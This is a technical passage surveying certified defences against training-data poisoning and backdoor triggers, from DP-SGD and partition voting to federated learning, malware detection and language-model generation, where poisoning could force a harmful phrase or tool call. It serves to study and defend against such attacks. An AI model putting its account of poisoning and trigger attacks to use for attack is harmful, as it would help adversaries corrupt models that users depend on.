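2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each example in the batch.
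3. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit, the clipping norm, to that length.
4. Add up the gradients, then add Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is σ times the clipping norm.
5. Use the noisy sum to update the model.

Clipping ensures that one example, however extreme, can move the sum by at most the clipping norm. The example has no effect on steps that leave it out of the batch. The developer must fix γ, σ, the clipping norm and the number of steps without looking at the untrusted data. If γ depended on the size of the training set, inserting one example would change how the learner samples all the others.

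Each training step leaks a little more about the data, so the privacy analysis must add up the leakage over all steps. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) used σ = 3, a clipping norm of 1 and batches of 128 images on average. For CIFAR-10, the sampling rate is γ = 128/50,000 = 0.00256, and 8 epochs (passes through the data) take 3,125 steps. They observe that with such a low sampling rate and so much noise, each step behaves much like one on the full data with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ/γ.

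This gives a quick estimate of the radius. One poisoned example shifts each step by at most γ/σ = 0.00085 standard deviations of the noise. Over many steps, the shift grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the noise grows only with the square root of that number. After 3,125 steps, the total shift is therefore at most √3,125 × 0.00085, or about 0.048 standard deviations per edit.

Let z(p) be the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normal variable falls with probability p. A total shift of μ can lower z(p_A) by at most μ and raise z(p_B) by at most μ, so the prediction stays the same if 2μ < z(p_A) − z(p_B). If p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.05, the right-hand side is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.93, and the radius is about 30 edits.

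For E epochs, an average batch size of B and n training examples, the shift per edit is √(EB/n)/σ. Doubling the noise σ doubles the radius if the vote stays the same, while training for four times as many epochs halves it. Four times as much data only doubles the radius, so the certified share of the data shrinks as the data set grows.

### Rényi accounting and its correction

In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) derived pointwise certificates for differentially private training and reported radii more than twice as large as those of earlier methods. They tracked privacy with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Its advantage is that the divergences of successive steps can be added together.

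To cover r poisoned examples instead of one, they replaced the sampling rate γ with 1 − (1 − γ)^r, the probability that a batch contains at least one of them. But they kept the assumption that the poison can move the gradient sum by at most one clipping norm. Saxena and colleagues point out that this assumption is wrong because a batch may contain several poisoned examples, which together can move the sum by up to r clipping norms. The published proof therefore does not support the larger radii.

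Their corrected bound divides the noise level σ by r, which is valid but very pessimistic. With γ = 0.00256 and r = 20 poisoned examples, about 5% of batches contain any poison, and only about 0.12% contain two or more. But the bound is calculated as if every contaminated batch contained all 20, which reduces the effective noise level from 3 to 0.15.

At these settings, the original mistake has little effect when few examples are poisoned. In the Gaussian estimate, the total shift depends on the average number of poisoned examples per batch, which is 0.0512 when 20 training examples are poisoned. The original analysis in effect uses 0.0500, an error of about 2%. The error becomes serious once batches often contain several poisoned examples. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the average batch contains 2.56, but the original analysis counts at most one. Even a small error invalidates a proof, so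 a developer can't rely on those radii without recomputing them.

### Certificates from the full privacy profile

A differentially private learner satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, with a larger ε allowing a smaller δ. Its privacy profile is the curve δ(ε), which gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. Certificates that use only one point on this curve ignore the information in the rest. In their review of smoothing methods, Rose and Oprea describe certificates from ordinary differential privacy and from Rényi divergences as sound but loose. They note that hockey-stick divergences, which define the privacy profile, are enough to recover the best possible certificate.

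Saxena and colleagues base their theorem on the whole curve. For any ε, the definition of privacy implies that the winning class keeps a probability of at least e^(−ε) · (p_A − δ(ε)) after the attack. Likewise, the probability of any prediction other than B stays at least e^(−ε) · (1 − p_B − δ(ε)). The developer can choose the most favourable ε for each bound separately. Class A still beats B if the two lower bounds sum to more than 1:

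max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p_A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1.

Here δ(ε) is the profile for the entire attack, not for one edit, and ε may be negative. Negative values give the bound that the "cat" example obtained from the complementary event. For 18 edits, a learner that is private with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 has δ(1.8) = 0 and δ(−1.8) = 1 − e^(−1.8). Putting ε = −1.8 into the first term gives 1 − 0.1 · e^1.8, the same 39.5% as before.

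To calculate the profile of DP-SGD, Saxena and colleagues consider insertions and deletions separately. A budget of R edits could mean R insertions, R deletions or any mixture, which makes R + 1 cases. Suppose the attacker inserts r₊ examples and deletes r₋. At each step, the number of deleted examples that would have been in the clean batch follows a binomial distribution, and each moves the sum by up to one clipping norm in one direction. The number of inserted examples in the poisoned batch is also binomial, and each moves the sum the other way. The clean and poisoned steps are then at worst as different as two one-dimensional mixtures of normal distributions:

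- clean: Σ P(i of the r₋ deleted examples in the batch) · N(i, σ²)
- poisoned: Σ P(j of the r₊ inserted examples in the batch) · N(−j, σ²)

Unlike the corrected Rényi bound, these mixtures give a batch with several poisoned examples only its true weight, which is usually tiny. Software then combines the steps numerically and produces a profile for each case.

The theorem has to hold in all R + 1 cases. Testing each case separately gives a stronger certificate than the simpler method of merging the profiles, by taking the largest δ at each ε, and testing the merged curve once. The merged curve allows for an attacker who uses different mixtures of insertions and deletions at different values of ε, but a real attacker has to pick one mixture. Saxena and colleagues show that separate testing gives a strictly stronger certificate in an example with 100 changes.

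They also prove that the DP-SGD certificate is tight in the black-box sense. Some pair of data sets and some way of computing gradients attains the worst case, so a larger certificate would need more information than the class probabilities and the noise settings. As with bagging, the worst case is artificial. Every poisoned example's gradient has the full clipping norm and points in the same direction at every step, and the prediction may depend on the noisy gradients of all the steps, not only on the finished model. In ordinary training, a poisoned example's gradient usually shrinks once the model has learned the example. A certificate that used this could be larger, but it would need assumptions about the network.

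### Private training compared with partitioning

Saxena and colleagues compared DP-SGD with DPA, using 100 partitions on CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 or 200 on MNIST. For both methods, they fine-tuned a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, so the certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. For DP-SGD, they used 50 randomly altered versions of each image to improve accuracy. They also froze the normalisation layers, which otherwise use statistics of the whole batch and so let one image affect the gradients of others. Freezing them gave much better accuracy than the substitute layers usually used in private training.

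The profile method certified higher accuracies than Rényi accounting. The main comparison with DPA used 8 epochs of private training, and in further tests with 10, 12 and 15 epochs the certificates weakened as training went on. The Gaussian estimate shows how each method converts the vote into a radius on CIFAR-10, assuming that the class probabilities are known exactly and ties go to the winner.

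| Vote for the top two classes | DP-SGD, 8 epochs | DP-SGD, 15 epochs | DPA, 100 partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | about 8 | about 5 | 15 |
| 90% and 5% | about 30 | about 22 | 42 |
| 98% and 1% | about 45 | about 33 | 48 |

For the same vote, DPA certifies more edits than DP-SGD in every row. With 8 epochs, DP-SGD's certified radius rises from about half of DPA's in the first row to more than 90% of it in the last. DP-SGD can certify more edits than DPA only when its models agree almost perfectly, because DPA with 100 partitions can certify at most 50 edits.

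In practice, however, the votes will differ, because each DPA model learns from about 500 images, while each DP-SGD model learns from all 50,000 with noise added to the gradients. Private training is the better choice only if the extra data makes its models considerably more consistent. This is most plausible when 500 examples are too few to learn the task at all, and least plausible with a strong pretrained network that needs few examples. Pretrained features therefore help DPA as well as private training.

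### Certifying against malicious users

In federated learning, many users train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some users, they train it on their own data, and the server averages the updates they send back. A malicious user can poison thousands of examples at once, or skip training and send a harmful update. Partitioning the examples doesn't help, because one bad update can reach every other user through the shared model.

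Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, deal with this by changing the unit of privacy from an example to a user. The server clips each user's whole update and adds Gaussian noise to the sum, which limits the effect of adding or removing any one user. The same algebra as before then certifies a prediction against k malicious users, however many examples each one poisons. Some of the attacks they tested multiply an update by 50, but the server still clips that update to the clipping norm. The guarantee assumes that the server is honest.

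With δ included, their condition is

k < ln[ (p_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (p_B(e^ε − 1) + δ) ] / (2ε),

where p_A and p_B are now the models' average confidence in each class instead of shares of a vote. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the radius falls from 14 to 12 when δ rises from zero to 0.0029, the value they used with 200 users.

Xie and colleagues averaged 1,000 trained models for each setting. When the models were trained with 200 users to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, ε = 0.63 gave 97% accuracy on clean data and certified some predictions against about four malicious users, or 2% of the total. This is close to the maximum, because the right-hand side of the formula would be only 4.5 at those values of ε and δ even if every model had complete confidence in the right class. Their main results treat the average over 1,000 models as exact, but they also give a version that allows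 for sampling error.

If the roughly 12,700 images of 0s and 1s are spread evenly, each user has about 63, so the certificate covers around 250 poisoned images held by four users, but not 250 spread over 250 accounts. The number of poisoned images therefore greatly understates the threat from an attacker who can easily register many accounts.

The certified number of users was largest at an intermediate level of privacy, with ε of about 0.63 for the digits, 0.15 for telling planes from birds in CIFAR-10, and 0.22 for classifying the sentiment of tweets. With a larger ε (weaker privacy), the formula gives a smaller certificate for the same confidence. With a smaller ε (stronger privacy), the added noise lowers the models' confidence and narrows the gap between the top two classes. The certified number also fell when users had different kinds of data, because the shared model was less accurate.

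By contrast, the bound on the attacker's expected cost, which Xie and colleagues extended from the work of Ma and colleagues, always improved with stronger privacy. They found it generally tight when there were few malicious users or the attack was strong, so the large gap in the earlier experiments does not always occur.

Some of their variants set the clipping norm to the median size of the users' updates. One user can shift the median and so change how the server clips everyone else's updates. They acknowledge that this slightly undermines both the privacy guarantee and the certificate.

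Another setting has ten larger participants, such as companies, each of which trains privately on its own data. The certificate then covers a number of poisoned examples instead of poisoned users. It assumes that even malicious participants follow the private training procedure and tamper only with their data. Since each example belongs to one participant, the overall privacy guarantee is the weakest of the participants' guarantees.

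### The cost of a larger radius

Estimating the class probabilities takes far more computation than DPA. In Saxena and colleagues' setup, training 1,000 private models for 8 epochs would take 8,000 passes through the data, with 50 versions of each image in every pass. Training a full set of DPA models takes the equivalent of at most 400 passes, since each image belongs to only one partition. Saxena and colleagues note that the private models can be trained in parallel and that certification happens offline.

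Training more models also brings diminishing returns. By the Gaussian estimate for 8 epochs on CIFAR-10, a unanimous vote certifies about 43 edits with 1,000 models and about 60 with 10,000.

Training many models to obtain a certificate also weakens privacy. Xie and colleagues point out that every training run uses the sensitive data again, so 1,000 models with a privacy guarantee of ε each have a combined guarantee of only 1,000ε. This doesn't affect the robustness certificate, which depends on how one edit changes the probabilities in a single run. But a vote among 1,000 models may no longer meaningfully protect anyone's data. A single private model does protect the data, but it has no deterministic certificate.

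Certifying more edits requires proportionally stronger privacy, because the protection weakens with every poisoned example. With δ = 0 and a vote of 90% to 5%, certifying 100 edits requires an ε below 0.019. In DP-SGD with 8 epochs on CIFAR-10, certifying 100 edits would take a noise level of about 9.8 instead of 3, and the models would still have to produce the same one-sided vote despite the added noise.

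## Certificates when the test input also carries a trigger

The certificates so far cover an attacker who changes only the training data. A backdoor attacker also adds a trigger to the test input. A training-only certificate still offers some protection, because it holds for any fixed input, including one with a trigger.

Suppose 50 DPA models trained on clean data classify two photographs of the same stop sign, one plain and one with a small sticker. On the plain photograph, 40 models vote "stop" and 8 vote "speed limit". On the stickered one, 30 vote "stop" and 18 vote "speed limit". If "stop" wins ties, the certified radius is 16 training-set edits for the plain photograph and 6 for the stickered one. With six edits or fewer, both photographs keep the label "stop", so the attacker cannot turn this sticker into a working trigger for this sign. With ten edits, the certificate still covers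 the plain photograph but not the stickered one, so the backdoor might work.

A more confusing sticker might leave 20 models voting "stop" and 28 voting "speed limit". The radius is then 3, but it applies to the wrong label, because the sticker has already changed the prediction without any poisoning. A training-only certificate covers the effect of poisoning on the prediction for a given photograph, not the effect of adding the sticker.

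Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, state the assumption that fills this gap, which is that the trigger would fail if the attacker had poisoned no training data. DPA and similar defences protect against backdoors when this assumption holds. It is plausible for an arbitrary small patch, but less so for a pattern designed to fool clean models.

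A joint certificate removes the assumption. Let π(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker can make from x, for instance by changing up to three pixels. The certificate then has to prove that

f(D′, x′) = f(D, x) for every D′ within r edits of D and every x′ in π(x).

Separate proofs of robustness to poisoning and to triggers don't guarantee robustness to both at once. Suppose two classes split the vote 31 to 19. Five edits to the training data can reduce the lead to 26–24, and so can a trigger that changes the votes of five other models. The winning class survives either attack alone but loses 21 to 29 when the attacker combines them.

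### Checking each model against the trigger

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) combines DPA with existing methods for proving that a network's prediction stays the same under small changes to its input. PECAN partitions the data and trains one model per partition, as DPA does. For each test input x, it then tries to prove that each model's prediction stays the same for every input in π(x). One of these methods, CROWN-IBP, computes lower and upper bounds on the scores that a network could give any input in π(x). If the lower bound for the predicted class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, the model's prediction cannot change within π(x).

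Let N₁ be the number of models that vote for the winner and pass, N₂ the number that vote for the runner-up and pass, and N₃ the number that fail. The certified radius is

r = ⌊ (N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2 ⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The proof follows DPA's. At most r models learn from changed partitions, so the winner keeps at least N₁ − r votes whatever the trigger. The runner-up can gain those r votes and all the votes of the models that failed, for a total of at most N₂ + N₃ + r. A radius of zero still guarantees that no trigger in π(x) works on a model trained on clean data. If the numerator is negative, there is no guarantee at all.

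For the plain stop sign, suppose that 32 of the 40 "stop" votes and 6 of the 8 "speed limit" votes pass, and the other 12 models fail. The radius falls from 16 to (32 − 6 − 12)/2 = 7. Each "stop" vote that fails lowers the radius by one edit, because the trigger might turn it into a vote for the rival.

With more than two classes, the rival in the formula should be the class with the most votes that pass. Zhang and colleagues define it as the runner-up in the ordinary vote, which can overstate the radius. Suppose the winner has 30 votes and a third class has 9, and all 39 pass, while the runner-up has 10 votes that all fail. Their formula gives a radius of 10. But a trigger could move the 10 failed votes to the third class, giving it 19, and six edits would then put it ahead by 25 to 24. Using the third class as the rival gives a correct radius of 5.

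PECAN also works when the developer has only the poisoned data and the input with the trigger. If the clean data and clean input differ from these by no more than the stated limits, a model trained on the clean data would give the clean input the same label that the poisoned model gives the input with the trigger, by the symmetry argument used for training-only certificates.

### Malware and image results

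Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on EMBER, a malware data set with 600,000 training files, each described by 2,351 features. The attack altered 600 harmless training files, 0.1% of the total, so that the model would treat certain feature values as signs of harmless software. Malware carrying those values in three features could then pass as harmless. PECAN and DPA each used 3,000 partitions and abstained whenever the certified radius was too small to cover all 600 altered files.

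| Defence | Malware with trigger: passed as harmless | Malware with trigger: caught | Malware with trigger: abstained | Clean files: correct | Clean files: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.16% | 32.84% | – | 98.37% | – |
| Isolation Forest (removes outliers) | 28.74% | 71.26% | – | 94.16% | – |
| DPA | 33.91% | 41.89% | 24.20% | 79.06% | 5.20% |
| CROWN-IBP on a single model | 6.64% | 28.87% | 64.49% | 62.04% | 32.27% |
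| PECAN | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 42.44% | 56.42% |
| FPA (splits the features) | 0.72% | 34.28% | 65.00% | 76.41% | 23.38% |

DPA's result shows how a valid training-only certificate can fail to stop a backdoor. DPA answered only when its radius was at least 1,200 edits, enough to cover the 600 altered files. An ensemble trained on clean data would therefore have given the same answers, including passing 33.91% of the malware with the trigger. Some of that malware would probably have passed without a trigger, since DPA misclassified 15.74% of the clean test files. But changing three features seems to have fooled many models trained on clean data too, contrary to the assumption that Wang and Feizi describe.

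PECAN classified only 2.19% of the malware as benign, and that figure appears to include files that the model would have missed anyway. But it abstained on more than half of the clean files, which someone then has to decide how to handle. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system could also try to cause more abstentions. When Zhang and colleagues made PECAN answer every time, it classified 25.47% of the malware with the trigger as benign and 89.15% of the clean files correctly, but those answers had no guarantee.

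FPA, by Hammoudeh and Lowd, did better than PECAN on this attack. It gives each model a different subset of the features, so a trigger that changes three features affects at most three models. This approach works less well for images, and FPA abstained on every input in the image tests, where each model received only 4 or 14 pixels. Zhang and colleagues add that FPA doesn't cover inserted or deleted examples.

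Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on images by using BadNets to poison 0.2% of the training set. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, this meant adding an 8 × 8 patch to 20 of the 10,000 images. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 95.54% of the test images that carried the patch. The rate fell to 6.21% with DPA and 0.87% with PECAN, but PECAN abstained on about 77% of these images. On MNIST, PECAN and DPA both reduced the success rate from 84.93% to 0.46%, and all their other results were identical too. PECAN has a setting that trades attack success against abstentions, and the value chosen for MNIST made it equivalent to DPA, so partitioning alone accounts for the MNIST result.

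Checking large networks is slow. With a more precise verifier, certifying one small photograph against 100 ResNet models took 42 minutes. CROWN-IBP is faster, but Zhang and colleagues could use it only with simple networks.

### Adding noise to the training data and the input

Noise can hide a trigger the same way it hides poisoned labels. RAB, a defence by Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to every training image and to the test image, trains a model, repeats this many times, and takes a vote among the models. It assumes a limit on the attacker's total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes across all the images. With pixel values from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, and so is changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each.

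If the noise has standard deviation σ, and z(p) has the same meaning as in the DP-SGD estimate, the prediction survives when

2 · distance/σ < z(p_A) − z(p_B).

With a vote of 90% to 5%, the certificate holds if the total distance is less than about 1.46σ. If the attacker moves m training images by a distance of 1 each and the trigger also has size 1, the total distance is √(m + 1). At σ = 1, the certificate covers one poisoned image but not two. Covering 100 would require noise of about σ = 7, seven times the full range from black to white, and the models would still have to produce the same vote.

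BagFlip (2022), an earlier defence by the same three researchers as PECAN, needs less noise because it also trains each model on a random subsample of the data, as in bagging, which leaves out most of the poisoned examples. With a fixed probability, it replaces each feature in the training examples and the test input with a random value, instead of adding Gaussian noise. Its certificate limits the number of features the attacker can change in each poisoned example and in the test input, but not the size of each change.

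On MNIST, BagFlip could replace pixels with 20% probability. On CIFAR-10 and EMBER, Zhang and colleagues had to reduce the probability to 5% to preserve ordinary accuracy, and certified accuracy was poor. These tests allowed the attacker to change only one feature of the input. Against the much larger BadNets patches, BagFlip's certified accuracy was zero.

In the one-feature tests on MNIST, PECAN with 3,000 partitions had the same ordinary accuracy as BagFlip and higher certified accuracy at every attack size. With 600 partitions, it did better than BagFlip only up to 0.23% poisoning, or 138 altered images. BagFlip also needed eight hours to prepare a table for calculating the radii, whereas PECAN uses a simple formula. PECAN can reuse its models for any number of test inputs. Methods that estimate a vote from randomly trained models have to divide their allowance for error among a fixed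 number of inputs, then train new models for any further inputs.

### Combining separate guarantees for training and inference

RAB and BagFlip each need a proof tailored to their particular noise. Saxena and colleagues instead analyse training and noisy inference separately, describing each by its privacy profile, δ(ε), and then combine the two profiles. They convert the combined profile into a certificate using the same condition as for private training alone.

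To treat DPA this way, they imagine picking one of its N models at random and giving it a noisy copy of the test input. If δ(ε) is the profile of the noise for the permitted triggers, the profile for the whole attack is

R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ(ε),

where R is the number of changes to the training data. With probability at most R/N, the chosen model comes from a changed partition, and the attacker may control its answer completely. Otherwise the attacker has only the trigger, which the noise partly hides. Rose and Oprea derive the same result and note that, with a hash, R must count a replaced example twice.

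For example, take N = 100 and a trigger whose size is half the standard deviation of the noise. At ε = 0, the noise profile is 0.197. With R = 20, the combined value is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.197 = 0.358. The certificate requires the vote margin to exceed twice this, or 0.716, so a vote of 90% to 5% is enough. For that vote, the largest R that works using only ε = 0 is 28, but choosing the best values of ε raises it to 34.

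The same method combines noisy inference with DP-SGD. The table gives estimated radii when the top class gets 90% of the vote and the runner-up gets 5%, for models trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 for 8 epochs at the noise level used earlier.

| Size of trigger relative to the noise | DP-SGD | DPA, 100 partitions |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 30 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 34 |
| 1 | 22 | 20 |

A small trigger weakens DP-SGD's certificate less than DPA's because both kinds of noise are approximately Gaussian. The shifts caused by the poison and the trigger then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a small trigger adds little to the total. With DPA, the combined effect is close to the sum of the two. In practice, the noise on the input will also change the votes, usually for the worse.

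Saxena and colleagues computed joint certificates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with both training methods. In another MNIST experiment, the attacker could make only small changes to a limited number of training images, and the trigger's size was at most 0.2. Changing a single pixel by a fifth of its range already reaches that limit, so a visible patch is far outside the certificate. DPA again takes much less compute than DP-SGD, because the developer trains its models once and then only samples noise for each input.

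### Four budgets in one certificate

Rose and Oprea give the attacker four separate budgets:

- the number of training examples the attacker can alter;
- how far the features of each altered example can move;
- whether its label can change as well;
- how far the test input can move.

The developer draws a random subsample of k training examples, adds noise to their features and, if needed, their labels, and trains a model on them. The model then classifies a noisy copy of the test input, and a vote over many such models decides the label. The resulting certificate is a region of attack budgets within which the prediction stays the same, rather than a single radius.

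The difficulty is that a training set of n examples has n^k possible ordered subsamples. Rose and Oprea use f-divergences, a family of measures of how different two probability distributions are, because these let them deal with subsampling and noise in turn. They group the subsamples by the number s of altered examples they contain. With m altered examples, s follows a binomial distribution with k draws and probability m/n. If each altered example moves by at most a, the trigger by at most b, and the noise is Gaussian, then the noisy clean and poisoned data are at most

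√(s·a² + b²) / σ

standard deviations apart for a given s. Averaging the divergence over s bounds the effect of the whole attack.

Suppose an attacker alters 600 of the 60,000 MNIST images by a distance of up to 0.5 each, and each model is trained on a subsample of 100 images with noise of σ = 0.5. A subsample contains one altered image on average. Total variation, the simplest f-divergence, limits how much any class probability can change. Its average here is 0.288, so a vote margin above 0.576 is enough to certify the prediction. Plain bagging can't certify robustness to this attack at all, because 63% of the subsamples contain an altered image. If the attacker can also add a trigger of size 0.25 to the test input, the required margin rises to 0.763. Rose and Oprea mainly use hockey-stick divergences, which can give larger certificates than total variation.

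Several earlier certificates are special cases of this method. With no noise, it gives the bagging certificate of Jia and colleagues for replaced examples. With random replacement of features, it gives BagFlip's certificate, with much less computation when the attacker can change only a few features. It also gives RAB's certificate when the divergence is calculated for RAB's single limit on total distance. The comparison also revealed some slack in BagFlip's certificate. The proof in effect allows for models that use information about which examples were drawn, but BagFlip's models don't use it, so they may be more robust than the certificate indicates.

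Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment. One MNIST task was to tell 1s from 7s, with the changes to each altered image and the trigger both limited to a distance of 1. Their method had a certified accuracy of over 45% on this task when the attacker altered 2% of the training set, or about 260 images. RAB certified nothing useful when more than 0.5% of the training set was altered. At the 2% level, each subsample of 100 digits contains about two altered images, whereas RAB's noise has to mask the changes to all 260 at once.

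These gains depend on the attacker making small changes. In tests without a trigger on MNIST, the radii were much larger than with plain bagging when the attacker could change each image by a distance of at most 1, but the advantage almost disappeared at a distance of 2. Adding a white 4 × 4 patch to a black background changes an image by a distance of 4. More noise could hide larger changes, but it also makes the images harder to learn from, and Rose and Oprea conclude that plain bagging is better once the necessary noise is too high.

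Adding noise to labels helped only on two-class tasks. In distinguishing 1s from 7s, strong noise on both images and labels extended the certificates to cover poisoning of 3.5% of the training set, again without a trigger in the test input. On the ten-class tasks, label noise gave no improvement over plain bagging, probably because each example has only one label, and randomly changing it destroys much more information than changing a few pixels.

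The framework does not cover inserted or deleted examples, no matter how small the trigger is, whereas PECAN's certificate and the DPA and DP-SGD certificates of Saxena and colleagues do.

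## Certificates for generated text and numerical predictions

The certificates so far apply to models that pick one label from a short list. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted DPA's vote to this setting in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*.

Treating the whole answer as one label doesn't work because there are too many possible answers, about 10^470 for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Models trained on different data rarely write exactly the same answer, so the votes are split among many answers and the winner has almost no margin.

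The models could vote on each token separately, but each token depends on those before it. A certificate for the fifth token is valid only if the first four stay the same. If poisoning changes the second token, the models continue from a different text, so their original votes on the fifth token no longer apply.

### Stability and validity

A label certificate treats every change as a failure, which suits some texts better than others. In a laboratory protocol, changing 2.3 g to 2.2 g could ruin the experiment. But if a user asks how to clean a kitchen counter, it makes no difference whether the answer begins with "You" or "To", as long as it doesn't recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two properties:

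- An answer is stable at radius r if no r edits to the training data can change any of its tokens.
- An answer is valid at radius r if no r edits can make the model produce a particular harmful output.

Stability can apply to the first few tokens instead of the whole answer.

Forcing a particular output usually takes more poison than merely changing the output. To change it, an attacker can promote whichever token is already in second place, while a particular token may start with zero votes and have to overtake every other token.

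### Targeted Partition Aggregation

Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) computes how many edits it takes to force a chosen token. As in DPA, each model learns from its own partition, and the proof assumes that one edit gives the attacker full control of one model's vote. The calculation works as follows:

1. Count the models' votes for the next token.
2. Move one vote from the token currently in the lead to the target token.
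3. Repeat until the target is in the lead.

The certified radius is one less than the number of votes the attacker must move. Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of an answer, and the attacker wants "Sure", which has no votes.

| Votes moved | "You" | "To" | "I" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
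| 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

An attacker needs six edits to force "Sure", so the answer is valid at radius 5. It is stable only at radius 1, because moving two votes from "You" to "To" changes the first token. Comparing "Sure" with "You" alone would give a validity radius of 4, since five edits put "Sure" ahead of "You". TPA certifies one more edit because the attacker also has to overtake "To".

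No attack can do better than this method. An edit gives the target at most one extra vote, so the attacker can only choose where to take that vote from, and taking it from the leader lowers the number of votes the target needs. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* describes the same procedure for finding the cheapest way to bribe voters in a plurality election. That problem can still be solved efficiently when each voter has a different price. A targeted certificate could therefore also account for how many edits it takes to change each model's vote, as EnsembleCert does, if the developer could work out those numbers.

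The published formula for TPA mistakenly includes the votes the target already has, so it returns the target's final number of votes instead of the number of edits. If the leader has 10 votes and the target has 4, the formula gives 7, but four edits are enough for the target to win 8 to 6. Subtracting the target's original votes corrects the formula.

Like DPA, TPA can certify robustness to at most about half as many edits as there are models. If all 20 models vote for "You", changing the first token to "Sure" or any other token takes 10 or 11 edits, depending on the tie rule.

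### From one token to a longer text

Several tokens can be certified by having the models vote on one token at a time and adding each winner to the prompt before the next vote. If the first token has a radius of at least r, up to r edits to the training data cannot change it, so the models vote on the second token with the same prompt as they would without the edits. The same reasoning applies to each later token. The radius for the whole passage is therefore the smallest radius of any token in it, and one close vote can limit the guarantee for all later tokens.

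For validity, the developer supplies the harmful phrase and tests it token by token. To test the third token, for example, the developer adds the first two to the prompt and uses TPA to find how many edits would force the third. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest radius. This is more cautious than necessary for ruling out the whole phrase, because an attacker has to force every token and so needs at least as many edits as the hardest one requires. The smallest radius also covers a model that has already begun the phrase.

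A validity certificate covers only the exact wording tested. A model that cannot produce "mix bleach with ammonia" might still produce "combine ammonia and bleach". Covering every dangerous paraphrase would require listing them all and taking the smallest of their radii.

Voting on every token is slow because all the models must finish one token before any can start the next. In phrase-level certification, each model generates several tokens on its own, and the models then vote on whole phrases. The certificates work as before, with phrases in place of tokens.

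Longer phrases can increase or reduce the radius. Suppose 11 of 20 models choose one token and 9 choose another, which gives a stability radius of 1. If the 11 all write the same phrase and no more than 3 of the 9 agree on another, the winning phrase has a radius of at least 4. But if 18 models agree on each of five tokens and a different two disagree each time, only 10 models write the winning phrase. The radius then falls from 8 to 4 if every other phrase gets one vote. When the phrase is the entire answer, almost every model may write something different.

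In tests, certifying five-token phrases gave validity guarantees similar to those for single tokens, with about a fifth of the computation. Later phrases had larger radii than earlier ones, partly because the models tended to end up giving the same standard refusal, which is stable but not useful if a model gives it to every request.

### Several prompts at once

If a chatbot gives dangerous advice and the user asks "Are you sure?", the attacker needs the model to repeat the advice. The same poisoned data has to work in every turn, which may be harder than working once. Ghitu and Wicker calculate this with an integer program based on the collective certificates of Chen and colleagues.

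The original program maximises the number of changed predictions, while the adapted program maximises the number of prompts on which one attack forces the harmful output. A model under the attacker's control narrows the target's gap by two votes if it had voted for one of the leading tokens, by one if it had voted for a less popular token, and not at all if it had already voted for the target. If the maximum is smaller than the number of turns in a conversation, the attacker can't force the harmful output on every turn.

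(The published theorem mistakenly gives the maximum as the number of safe prompts.)

### Experiments on tool calling

The largest experiment covers models that call external tools, such as a program that transfers money. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples from the Toucan data set, involving 150 tools, into 500 partitions of 100 examples each. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to follow instructions, on each partition. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

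| Training method | Correct tool chosen | Median radius (edits) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40% | – |
| LoRA on the last 3 layers | 54% | 163 |
| LoRA on all layers | 67% | 249 |

The median of 249 edits is 0.5% of the training data and almost the maximum for 500 models. These edits could be 249 insertions or 124 replacements. The test treated every other valid tool call as harmful, so the attacker could aim for whichever was easiest to force, which makes validity in this experiment close to stability.

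These medians are not directly comparable with those for image classifiers, because they also include wrong answers. The models agreed almost unanimously on at least half of the prompts, but the vote chose the wrong tool a third of the time. All 500 models start from the same base model and train on only 100 examples each, so they probably share many of its mistakes. Agreement that comes from shared mistakes produces a large radius without making the answer more likely to be right.

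The results don't show how much partitioning reduces accuracy, because they include no figure for a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples. Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Training only the last three layers sped this up by a factor of up to 5.9. Running all the models in parallel could bring the time back to about 0.3 seconds, but would need far more hardware.

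### Experiments on preference alignment

A second set of experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Ghitu and Wicker divided the data into 20 partitions and trained a model on each with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. For validity, they used the helpful but potentially unsafe answers in the data as the harmful targets. The table gives the share of prompts with a guarantee for the first token, which often determines whether a model refuses a request.

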